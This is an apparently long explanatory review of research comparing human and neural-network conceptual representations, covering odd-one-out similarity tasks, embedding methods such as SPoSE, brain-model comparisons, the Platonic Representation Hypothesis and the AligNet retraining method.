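Some triplets have an obvious answer and others do not. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives cat, dog and candelabra as an easy case and knife, table and candelabra as an ambiguous one. To measure how far people agree, the team that ran the first experiments collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. If 15 of the 25 people choose the table, a model that chooses the table agrees with 60 percent of them, and any other answer does worse. The repeated triplets put the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, at about 67 percent, and a later estimate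 for the larger dataset is about 69 percent. Since guessing scores 33 percent, a score of 50 percent is roughly halfway between guessing and the noise ceiling.

### From choices to dimensions

With so few of the triplets covered, most pairs of objects have hardly any data of their own. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced a way round this called SPoSE, short for Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding. It describes each object by a list of weights *w* on a small number of dimensions. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the probability that people keep objects *i* and *j* together when the third object is *k* is

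$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot w_j}}{e^{w_i \cdot w_j} + e^{w_i \cdot w_k} + e^{w_j \cdot w_k}}$$

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "metal" and "furnishes a room", and the weights are (1, 0) for the knife, (0, 1) for the table and (1, 0.5) for the candelabra. The dot products are 1 for knife and candelabra, 0.5 for table and candelabra, and 0 for knife and table. Raising *e* to these powers gives 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 5.37. The model therefore predicts that people will leave out the table and keep the knife and candelabra together in 2.72/5.37, or about 51 percent, of cases. It predicts that they will leave out the knife in 31 percent and the candelabra in 19 percent.

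The fitting procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Weights cannot be negative, so a high value on one dimension can't cancel out a high value on another. A penalty pushes each weight towards zero unless that weight improves the predictions, so most objects end up with only a few sizeable weights. Researchers name the dimensions only after the fitting, by looking at the objects with the highest weights on each one and choosing a label such as "animal-related" or "red".

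The 2019 paper reports that the weights predicted 63.7 percent of held-out choices, not far below the ceiling, while none of the ready-made word vectors in the comparison reached 50 percent. A stricter test used 48 objects, each from a different category. The researchers refitted the weights without any triplet that contained two of these objects, and so had to predict the similarities among the 48 from how each related to all the other objects. The predicted similarities correlated with the measured ones at .90.

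The exact number of dimensions matters less than how well they predict choices. SPoSE produced 49 dimensions from the first set of choices and 66 from the larger one. *VICE* describes a successor that also estimates how uncertain each weight is, and it produced 68 dimensions from the larger set.

### Image models in 2022

Muttenthaler and colleagues used the human choices to test a wide range of vision models. They computed each model's choices from the cosine similarities between its image embeddings. The correlation between a model's odd-one-out score and its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was only r = 0.099, although they had expected that better classifiers might also have more human-like similarities.

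The task format does not explain this result, because better classifiers did score better on triplets built from the existing categories of another image collection. A more likely reason is that ImageNet accuracy measures how well a model separates categories, not which categories it places near each other. A classifier can tell violins from canoes perfectly and still place violins closer to canoes than to cellos.

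To find out what did matter, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared models that differed in only one respect. Networks with the same architecture scored quite differently depending on their training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. Architecture made little difference when the objective was the same, even though the networks' ImageNet accuracy varied. Making a network larger did not consistently help. Models trained on images with captions, or on larger and more diverse collections than ImageNet, agreed with people substantially better. Among the caption-trained models, however, better classifiers tended to agree with people less.

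Agreement also varied by subject. The models captured what makes foods and animals similar but did poorly on sports equipment and on objects associated with royalty. This makes sense if the models rely mostly on appearance, since a crown and a throne look very different.

The models' embeddings contained much of the information people use to judge similarity but gave it the wrong weight, which lowered their scores. The researchers showed this by using human choices to learn a linear transformation, which stretches, shrinks and mixes the directions of a model's embedding space. The transformation raised the scores on images not used to learn it, and on two other datasets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

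### Multimodal models since then

Later models can look at three pictures and answer the question directly. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), E, Du and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model that processes text and images, on 453,642 triplets. The models either answered at once or first reasoned step by step in writing. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched people's.

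| Version of Qwen3-VL | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5 | 53.4 |
| 8 billion parameters | 40.5 | 52.3 |
| 30 billion parameters | 37.1 | 55.4 |

Reasoning before answering raised scores by 12 to 18 points without any change to the models. The largest version did worst when it answered at once, barely better than guessing, and best when it reasoned first. Even then, its score was only about 62 percent of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on data from psychology experiments, scored 52.0.

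Newer models were not always better. On a sixth of the same triplets, the older Qwen2.5-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 56.6 after reasoning, and Google's Gemma 3 scored 55.8. Much larger models might do better, since all of these are fairly small, but nothing in the table suggests that size alone would be enough.

A model's overall pattern of similarity judgements can match people's better than its individual choices suggest. E and colleagues pooled Qwen2.5-VL's choices for 48 objects into a table of similarities, which had a correlation of .73 with the similarities from people's choices. Pooling averages out the disagreements on ambiguous triplets, where people also disagree with one another.

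E and colleagues also gave the 4-billion-parameter model a hint. For each triplet, they identified which of the 66 human dimensions most influenced people's choice and told the model to reason about that dimension. Its score fell from 53.4 to 49.0. Naming the criterion people had used, such as how metallic the objects are, was evidently not enough to make the model apply it as people do.

### What the choices depend on

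Two systems can make the same choice for different reasons. One way to check for this is to fit dimensions to a model's choices, as SPoSE does for people's. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, using about 4.7 million choices each from GPT-3.5, which received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received photographs.

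The researchers could interpret many of the dimensions, including ones for animals, food, electronics and transport, and these had human counterparts. The dimensions also reflected familiar categories, although the fitting procedure was given no information about them. Du and colleagues assigned each of 1,112 objects to the nearest of 18 category averages. This method categorised 83 percent of the objects correctly using GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78 percent using Gemini's and 87 percent using people's.

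All three sets have 66 dimensions because Du and colleagues kept 66 for each model to match the human set. For all three, predictions had stopped improving noticeably at about 60 dimensions.

The paper also reports how accurately each system's dimensions predict its own choices, with 56.7 percent for GPT-3.5, 63.4 percent for Gemini and 64.1 percent for people. These figures do not directly compare models with people. The highest possible accuracy also differs between systems, since models do not always repeat their answers. After allowing for guessing, the dimensions capture about 74 percent of what is predictable in each model's choices and about 91 percent in people's. A larger part of the models' behaviour therefore depends on something that the 66 dimensions miss.

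The sets also differed in content. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red and black, and for shapes such as tubes and grids. The models had dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock that people lacked, and people seem to use broader ones such as food instead. These differences may be connected, because a model whose choices depend little on colour would have more of its 66 dimensions free for narrow categories.

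In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite difference in a different kind of model. They studied VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, using 20 million choices calculated from its embeddings of 24,102 photographs. The method behind *VICE* gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from which system, judged whether each was mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly semantic (such as "food-related"), or a mixture. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same tendency.

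The similarities derived from the two sets of dimensions correlated at .55. Some pairs of dimensions correlated more strongly, at up to .80, but even good matches could be misleading. On the dimension that corresponded to "animal" for people, VGG-16 gave low values to some pictures of animals and high values to pictures of cages and wire mesh. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, so VGG-16 may have confused the two, like the classifier that confused wolves with snow.

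Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the predicted choices to see which dimension mattered most for each triplet. In a sizeable share of cases, the network and people chose the same odd one out based on quite different dimensions. An odd-one-out score counts such cases as full agreement.

Together, the two studies suggest that people rely on visual properties more than models trained on text do, but less than networks trained to classify photographs. GPT-3.5 used colour and shape less than people do, while VGG-16 relied more on visual properties in general. CLIP, which learned from both images and captions, was also more visual than people but less so than VGG-16. Gemini fits this pattern less well, because it received photographs but still lacked several of the human colour and shape dimensions. The studies also labelled their dimensions in different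 ways, and only Mahner and colleagues report that their raters did not know the source of the dimensions.

### Which ingredients make a difference

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) did for language models what Muttenthaler and colleagues had done for vision models. It tested 77 open models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, on 128 THINGS objects such as lion, banjo and car. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two items was more similar to a third. The researchers used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, then moved, rotated and rescaled this space to fit the human one as closely as possible (a Procrustes alignment). A model's score was the share of the variation in the human space that its fitted space accounted for.

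Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, had the clearest effect. Parameter count and training on images made little difference. The paper is less consistent about what else matters. Its abstract highlights the size of the attention heads, the components that relate the words of a text to one another. The caption to its main results instead lists the width of two other parts of the network and the length of text the model can process.

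The effect of instruction tuning has at least two possible explanations. Tuning may reorganise a model's concepts, and Studdiford and colleagues found that tuned models grouped members of the same category more tightly. Or an untuned model may just be worse at answering questions. It could represent lions as closer to tigers than to banjos and still fail to reply "tiger", and random errors of this kind would make its concepts look less human. The scores are based entirely on answers, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right. The effects of the other factors are also hard to separate, because the researchers used existing models that differ in many ways at once. For example, wider networks usually have more parameters.

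Scores on some standard benchmarks, such as BigBench Hard, tracked alignment better than others, but none fully accounted for the differences between models. Benchmarks therefore cannot replace measuring alignment directly.

### The same concepts in different tasks

If a model has a stable organisation of concepts, different tasks should reveal roughly the same one. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They compared three sets of human data: features that students in Belgium had listed in Dutch, Americans' choices of which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and other Americans' similarity ratings on a seven-point scale. The distances between concepts in one task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the other for features and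 choices, 84 percent for features and ratings, and 72 percent for choices and ratings.

GPT-3 did the same three tasks, and two versions of Google's FLAN did the last two. In each task, the models' structures were fairly similar to people's, but each model's structures varied more from task to task than people's did. Researchers could therefore conclude from one task that GPT-3 organises tools and reptiles much as people do, and get a different result from another.

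The test was easy, since a system could score well largely by separating reptiles from tools, and this makes the models' failure more notable. Neither the human choices nor the human ratings distinguished much between kinds of reptile or kinds of tool, so the high human figures do not show that people agree on finer distinctions. The models are also several generations old.

Later work offers some evidence of more stable structure. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the representations that language models form while they infer a concept from the text of a prompt. These converged on a structure that did not depend on context and that predicted human judgements. This does not quite contradict Suresh and colleagues, who compared answers across several tasks, because it concerns internal representations in one kind of task. A model's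 answers can still vary a great deal with how it reaches them, as the gap between Qwen3-VL's immediate and reasoned choices shows.

### Similarity depends on context

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky objected to treating similarity as distance in a space. The distance between two points is fixed and the same in both directions, but people's similarity judgements depend on context and can be asymmetric: someone may find a penguin more like a typical bird than a typical bird is like a penguin. If so, comparing two fixed tables of similarities, one from people and one from a model, leaves out part of what the comparison is meant to measure.

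In 1986, Robert Nosofsky showed that a spatial model could accommodate much of the effect of context if the dimensions changed in importance. The objects keep their positions, but each dimension *m* has a weight that depends on what people are attending to:

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_m w_m (x_{im} - x_{jm})^2}$$

An example from Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment*, shows how this works. The triplet consists of a horse and cart, a dog and a canoe. Give each object a 1 or a 0 for "animal" and for "vehicle", so that the horse and cart is (1, 1), the dog (1, 0) and the canoe (0, 1). With equal weights, the horse and cart is as close to the dog as it is to the canoe, and there is no clear odd one out. Now suppose that people see a picture of a deer beforehand, which raises the weight of "animal" to 0.8 and lowers that of "vehicle"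 to 0.2. The horse and cart is now √0.2 or about 0.45 from the dog and √0.8 or about 0.89 from the canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out. People who saw the deer did choose the canoe. (Changing the weights cannot explain asymmetry, because the formula still gives the same distance in both directions.)

Born and colleagues built a version of this idea into vision models. The embedding of a context image determines how much each direction in the embedding space counts when the model compares the other three images. They trained this component on about a million human judgements and compared it with a similar adjustment that ignored context. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

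| Vision model | Original | Adjusted, without context | Adjusted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |

Context added between 7 and 10 points, and a similar amount in versions of the same models that had already been retrained on human-like judgements with a method called AligNet. However, the data favoured this result. People in the original experiment saw one image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues used the central image as the "context" and grouped the two chosen images with an unchosen one, which they treated as the odd one out. The participants had never compared these three images with one another. They had compared each with the central image, so a model that ignored it was bound to do worse. The researchers acknowledge that their conversion assumes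 the two chosen images are more similar to each other than to the rest.

The THINGS results suggest that context is a smaller problem when the three objects are chosen at random. SPoSE gives each pair of objects a fixed similarity, whatever the third object is, and predicts about 64 percent of choices against a ceiling of 67 percent. This leaves only about three percentage points for any effect of the third object on how similar the other two seem. Context may also lower the ceiling, since one person may have been thinking about cooking and another about metal, but a model without access to their thoughts could not predict such differences.

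A low correlation between people and a model may mean that they use the same dimensions but give them different importance, which Nosofsky's weights would capture. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson, Nosofsky and colleagues, 2025) tested this with photographs of 360 rocks. The researchers asked several models to rate the similarity of every pair, arranged the rocks in an eight-dimensional space based on each model's ratings, and aligned that space with one based on people's ratings. The alignment could stretch or shrink each dimension, which removed differences in importance. GPT-4o's dimensions then correlated with people's at about .93 for lightness, .86 for grain size and .91 for shininess, but only .32 for the difference between red and green. The last figure rose to .80 when the researchers allowed GPT-4o ten dimensions instead of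 eight, because the model represented hue across dimensions that the smaller space had left out.

The researchers also used these spaces to predict how people would sort 120 rocks into ten categories they had just learned. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's answers better than the space built from human similarity ratings. However, most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, so the human space was noisy, while the models rated every pair. The result therefore does not mean that the models represent human concepts better than people do.

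### Answers and hidden states

Studies that put questions to a model assume that its answers reflect its internal organisation. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models did two tasks with 5,000 common nouns. In one, they chose the two words most closely related to a given noun from a set of 16. In the other, they named five words they associated with the noun. From more than 17.5 million trials, the researchers calculated how similar the nouns were according to each task, then compared these results with the cosine similarities between the models' hidden states, the representations inside their layers.

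Similarities from the choice task correlated with those in a model's hidden states at .43, and similarities from free association at only .18. The average hidden-state similarities of the other seven models predicted a model's own better than its answers did, with a correlation of .74. The answers did contain some information specific to the model, but adding the choice data to a prediction based on the other models and two sets of word embeddings raised the explained variance by only about two percentage points.

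Part of the gap between the two tasks comes from how they sample a model's knowledge. In the choice task, every word eventually appears as a candidate for every other. In free association, a model can produce any word, so two related words may have few associations in common, which makes their measured similarity unreliable. The same problem could explain some of the inconsistency that Suresh and colleagues found between tasks, although a similar problem affected their human data, which were more consistent across tasks.

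Du and colleagues compared similarities derived from models' answers in an odd-one-out task with similarities derived from their internal distances. The two correlated at .55 in Llama 3.1 and .38 in Qwen2-VL. Llama 3.1's answers and distances matched people's similarities about equally well (.51 and .49), but Qwen2-VL's answers matched them much better than its distances did (.70 against .42). Qwen2-VL therefore looks more human-like than Llama 3.1 when judged by answers, but less human-like when judged by distances.

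Similarity can be measured from a model's answers or from its hidden states, and the better measure depends on the purpose. People who work with a model see its answers, so answers are the better guide to misunderstandings in conversation. Answers are weaker evidence for a researcher who wants to attach named concepts to a model's internals, because a model can give human-like answers even when the corresponding concepts are not close together in its hidden states.

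A model's answers may accurately reflect what it has learned even when they agree poorly with the distances between its representations. Cosine similarity counts every direction in the space equally, while a model may use only some of them to answer a given question. Muttenthaler and colleagues brought the similarities of an unchanged vision model closer to people's by using linear transformations to reweight the directions. Agreement also depends on the layer and on how the hidden states are extracted. When Schiekiera and colleagues took hidden states from a prompt that asked about a word's meaning, agreement with the choice task peaked about 30 percent of the way through the network. When they averaged over 50 ordinary sentences containing the word, it peaked at about 72 percent. The reported .43 is an average over all layers and extraction methods, so the best layer of a given model may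 agree with its answers considerably better.

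## Comparisons with the brain and between models

The mismatches between people's concepts and models' representations would matter less if they shrank as models improved. In tests by Shani and colleagues, larger language models did not match English categories any better than smaller ones, and model size made little difference to the similarity judgements that Studdiford and colleagues collected. Yet there is an influential argument that capable networks should all arrive at the same representations, whatever data they learn from, and that brains share them.

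Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should recover the structure behind them.

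"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to become more alike. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on many tasks narrows the options. Larger networks cover more possible solutions, so they are more likely to include the best one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should keep a very large network from settling on a needlessly complicated one.

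Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling observations that occur close together from random pairs. The similarity that such a network assigns to observations *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant, a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If robins and worms each appear in 10 percent of scenes, and appear together in 5 percent, the ratio is 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5 and the similarity is log 5, or about 1.61. If every event produced exactly one photograph and one description, the ratio would be the same for photographs as for descriptions, and a network trained on either would learn the same similarities. Real data don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no photograph plainly expresses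 a belief in free speech.

### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. For each item, they listed the *k* pictures nearest to its picture in the vision model's space and the *k* captions nearest to its caption in the language model's space. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists, averaged over the whole collection:

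$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{picture}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{caption}}(i)|}{k}$$

For example, the three nearest pictures to a robin might show a sparrow, a thrush and a red apple, while the three nearest captions describe a sparrow, a thrush and a worm. Two of the three match, so the robin scores 2/3.

The strongest support for the hypothesis comes from a comparison using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, with *k* set to 10. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models, although they were trained without pictures. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more closely.

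But the language models' scores reached only 0.16, which means that about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched on average. Random lists would share about 0.1, so the agreement is about 16 times what chance would produce, though the two lists still differ on most entries. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

### The dispute over convergence

Part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two features of larger models inflate similarity scores. Larger models have embeddings with more dimensions, and some measures find similarity even between random embeddings when the number of dimensions is large relative to the number of items. Larger models also have more layers, so reporting only the best-matching pair of layers makes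 a high score by chance more likely.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of layers. They took the score τ that only about 5 percent of shuffles exceeded and rescaled the real score *s* so that τ became zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

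For instance, a raw score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction greatly weakened the trend on measures of overall layout. On one such measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from .86 to .45, but it stayed near .85 when agreement was measured by shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are coming to agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

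Even that agreement may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that an item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 make up the nearest 1 percent, and that in a collection that small, a car's neighbours may be the few other vehicles. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. But the overlap between vision and language held steady when the neighbour lists grew with the collection to include the nearest 1 percent each time.

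Vision and language models might agree less than two vision models do because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. Koepke and colleagues tested this on another set of photographs, with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, agreement between vision and language models, measured by representational similarity analysis, was 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between vision models.

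They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but differ in the finer arrangement within them. Their figures support this finer difference less clearly than the enlarged collections do. Agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 percent of the level for vision models within single categories, and hardly different between category averages, at about 84 percent.

The tendency for more capable language models to match vision models more closely has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not follow the earlier trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though they partly did when it was measured by tests closer to text prediction. All the vision models in this comparison came from one family, so better vision models might still raise the scores.

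Shani and colleagues also found that language models matched people more closely on broad kinds than on detail, reproducing human categories better than human typicality ratings. But models could converge with one another without becoming more like people. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept much of the evidence for shared structure but reject the inference that this is the structure of reality. All the data come from human activity on Earth, so the shared structure may reflect human bodies, brains and surroundings. That would be good for semantic alignment, because models need to match human concepts.

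Convergence between models also would not settle what their representations refer to. For example, two models that both confused wolves with snow would agree perfectly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this question of reference with what philosophers call the disjunction problem.

### Predicting neurons from models, and models from neurons

Researchers can test convergence by comparing models with brains as well as with each other. They usually show the same pictures to a network and to an animal or person, then use linear regression to predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the network's unit activations. They score the network by how well these weights predict responses to pictures left out of the fitting.

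In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) treats convergence between brains and networks as the default and lists four departures from it. The most obvious is that networks account for only about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. This figure has barely changed in ten years. Mineault cites a 2025 study by Linsley, Feng and Serre in which networks with a classification accuracy above about 70 percent predicted these neurons less well and agreed less with human judgements. Gokce and Schrimpf found that more training data kept improving agreement with behaviour, while agreement with neurons levelled off. The two studies differ on behaviour, but neither suggests that scale will close the gap with the brain.

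Mineault also describes a gap in geometry, based largely on work by Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar at York University in Canada. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026) reverses the usual test by measuring how well neurons predict a network's units, rather than how well the units predict neurons. Suppose a brain area responds only to an object's shape, and a network has one unit for shape and another for fine texture. The usual test gives 100 percent, because regression can ignore the texture unit. The reverse test averages 50 percent, because the neurons predict the shape unit perfectly and the texture unit not at all.

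The researchers used 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object: bears, elephants, faces, apples, cars, dogs, chairs, planes, birds and zebras. They also used 300 outlines, drawings and other stylised images of the same objects, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), a conference report of the work, describes recordings from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. The monkeys had to tell the objects apart in 45 tasks, one for each pair, and 80 people also provided performance data.

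Models that explained about 50 percent of the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. The two monkeys' neurons, by contrast, predicted each other about equally well. Muzellec and Kar therefore distinguish "common" units, which the neurons can predict, from "unique" ones, which they cannot. In the conference data, the tenth of units that matched the neurons best predicted the choices of people and monkeys better than the tenth that matched them worst.

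A few hundred recording sites cover a tiny part of the cortex, so some model units may look unique only because nobody recorded the relevant neurons. The symmetry between monkeys does not settle this, since both samples are small. Better evidence comes from networks trained to withstand adversarial changes, which are small alterations to an image that fool a classifier. The neurons predicted these networks' units better than those of ordinarily trained networks, which suggests part of the asymmetry comes from fragile features that ordinary training produces.

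Brains and models may still share a core set of dimensions. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 vision models and found that models that shared more dimensions with others also predicted macaque neurons better (r = .74). Mineault reconciles such results with the asymmetry by noting that many common measures mostly reflect the few directions along which responses vary most. Brains and networks can share those directions even if the network has many smaller dimensions of its own, which barely affect the measures.

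Brains also seem to match one another more simply than networks match brains. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* reports that a rotation is enough to translate one person's visual-cortex space into another's, with distances almost unchanged. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should count as brain-like only if its internal activity differs from a brain's no more than brains differ from one another. The networks that Muzellec and Kar tested do not meet this standard.

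### Who did what to whom

In ordinary text, sentences about similar things tend to use similar words, so a model can match brain activity by tracking words alone. Comparing language models with the brain therefore requires sentences that share words but differ in meaning. For *When word order matters*, published in *eLife*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18 to separate the effects of wording and meaning. One set starts from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Swapping the cameraman and the director keeps every word but changes who brought the equipment to whom.

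Fodor and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people as they read each sentence four times. They then compared how similar the brain activity was for different sentences with how similar the sentences were in four kinds of model. The first and simplest averages the embeddings of a sentence's words and ignores their order. The second is the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and its result is an average over five of them. The third represents each sentence as a graph of concepts and relations, and the fourth keeps a separate embedding for each role, such as the one who acts. Another 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table gives correlations for the 918 pairs of sentences within the same set.

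| Model | With brain activity (language areas) | With people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | −.204 | .437 |
| Transformers | −.045 | .639 |
| Graph of relations | .047 | .533 |
| Separate embedding for each role | .070 | .698 |

The transformers did better than the word average, but sentences with swapped roles were more similar in the transformers than in the brain data or the raters' judgments. The models that represent roles explicitly matched the brain data most closely.

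The correlations with brain activity are tiny, however, and the correlation for people's ratings is about zero. If the scans had captured sentence meaning as people judge it, that correlation should have been much higher. The scans also showed similar activity for any two long sentences, whatever they meant. The ranking of the models held after corrections for sentence length and for activity in visual areas, so it is more trustworthy than any single correlation.

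The role-based model relied on GPT-4 to identify who did what to whom. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at .838, higher than any model in the table. The study therefore does not show that language models miss these roles, only that distances between sentence embeddings gave them too little weight. Schiekiera and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and hidden states for single nouns.

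The result also helps explain why transformers had looked more brain-like in earlier work. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* fed models altered versions of sentences and used the models' output to predict the brain activity of people who had read the originals. The models' success depended mostly on what the words meant and little on how they were arranged.

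### What brain activity adds to judgements

Researchers can record a neural response without asking anyone a question, so they can study monkeys and avoid some effects of a task's wording. Recordings can also show how a response changes over time. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes cells in macaques that at first respond to any object, then quickly switch to responding only to faces. A typicality rating gives only the end result of such a process, and most artificial networks have no equivalent switch.

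But brain activity is only an indirect measure of a person's concepts. Fodor and colleagues' ratings were far more reliable than their scans, and scan results depend on the region chosen and the participants' task. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with neurons in two macaques and found a poorer match when the animals were telling objects apart than when they were just looking.

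Predicting brain activity is also limited evidence that a model works like the brain, because regression can pick whatever is useful from thousands of units. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) found that networks of quite different designs all predicted human visual cortex well after training and fitting. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) used scans of eight people to show that models with identical scores can capture different dimensions of the activity. One remedy is to test models where they disagree. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes work in which leading models seemed equally good at predicting neurons but differed in how well they could generate images that would drive a monkey's neurons to a chosen level of activity.

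A good prediction of brain activity also doesn't depend on the units that look most like concepts. Some units in a vision network respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, as some areas of the human brain do. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that these units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in the matching brain areas. This result calls for caution about Du and colleagues' finding that their models' dimensions aligned with activity in face and place areas.

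A correlate can predict something without causing it. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of the Parkinson's drug L-DOPA, whose side effects could help predict how well it works although they do not cause the improvement. The clearest example involving concepts is *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell and colleagues, 2024), which used language models to predict the visual responses of four people and six macaques to 1,000 captioned photographs, giving the models only the captions. The pattern of success was markedly similar in both species. Macaques have no words for what they see, so a language model can predict a brain's visual activity without sharing any named concept with it. Conwell and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the visual world, which language also reflects.

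## Retraining models on human judgements

All the comparisons so far measure how closely finished models agree with people. They can't show whether closer agreement would make a model better, because models that agree more closely with people also differ from the rest in training data, size and much else. A more direct test is to change a model's representation to fit human judgements and see what else changes.

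The largest test of this kind is AligNet, which Google DeepMind and several German institutes published in *Nature* in November 2025 as *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) argue that vision models represent close relatives, such as breeds of dog, fairly well, and that the models' main weakness is in broad relations, such as between a dog and a fish, which look different but are both animals.

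### How AligNet works

AligNet uses people's odd-one-out choices about the objects in THINGS to adapt a single model, the teacher, which then produces training data for other models, the students. AligNet does not train the students directly on the human choices because these cover only 1,854 photographs, one for each object. Powerful models overfit to such a small set of pictures and lose many of their earlier skills, as Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*.

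The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a model that learned from pictures paired with text. The researchers kept its network as it was and fitted an affine map to its embeddings:

$$x' = Wx + b$$

Here *W* is a linear transformation of the space, and *b* shifts every embedding by the same amount. A penalty keeps *W* close to a uniform scaling, so that most objects keep their nearest neighbours. With this map, the teacher's score on the THINGS choices rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, against a noise ceiling of 66.67.

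Most THINGS triplets have an answer from only one person, so it is unclear whether the choice was easy or close to a coin toss. The researchers therefore used the method from *VICE* to estimate how likely people were to choose each of the three objects, and fitted the map to these probabilities.

The adapted teacher then embedded about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, and the researchers used k-means to sort the embeddings into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. Students trained on completely random triplets did much worse in later tests. For each triplet, the teacher's similarities give a soft label, which consists of the probabilities that each of the three possible pairs belongs together.

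Finally, the researchers trained the students to reproduce the soft labels. If the teacher's probabilities are *p* and the student's are *q*, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

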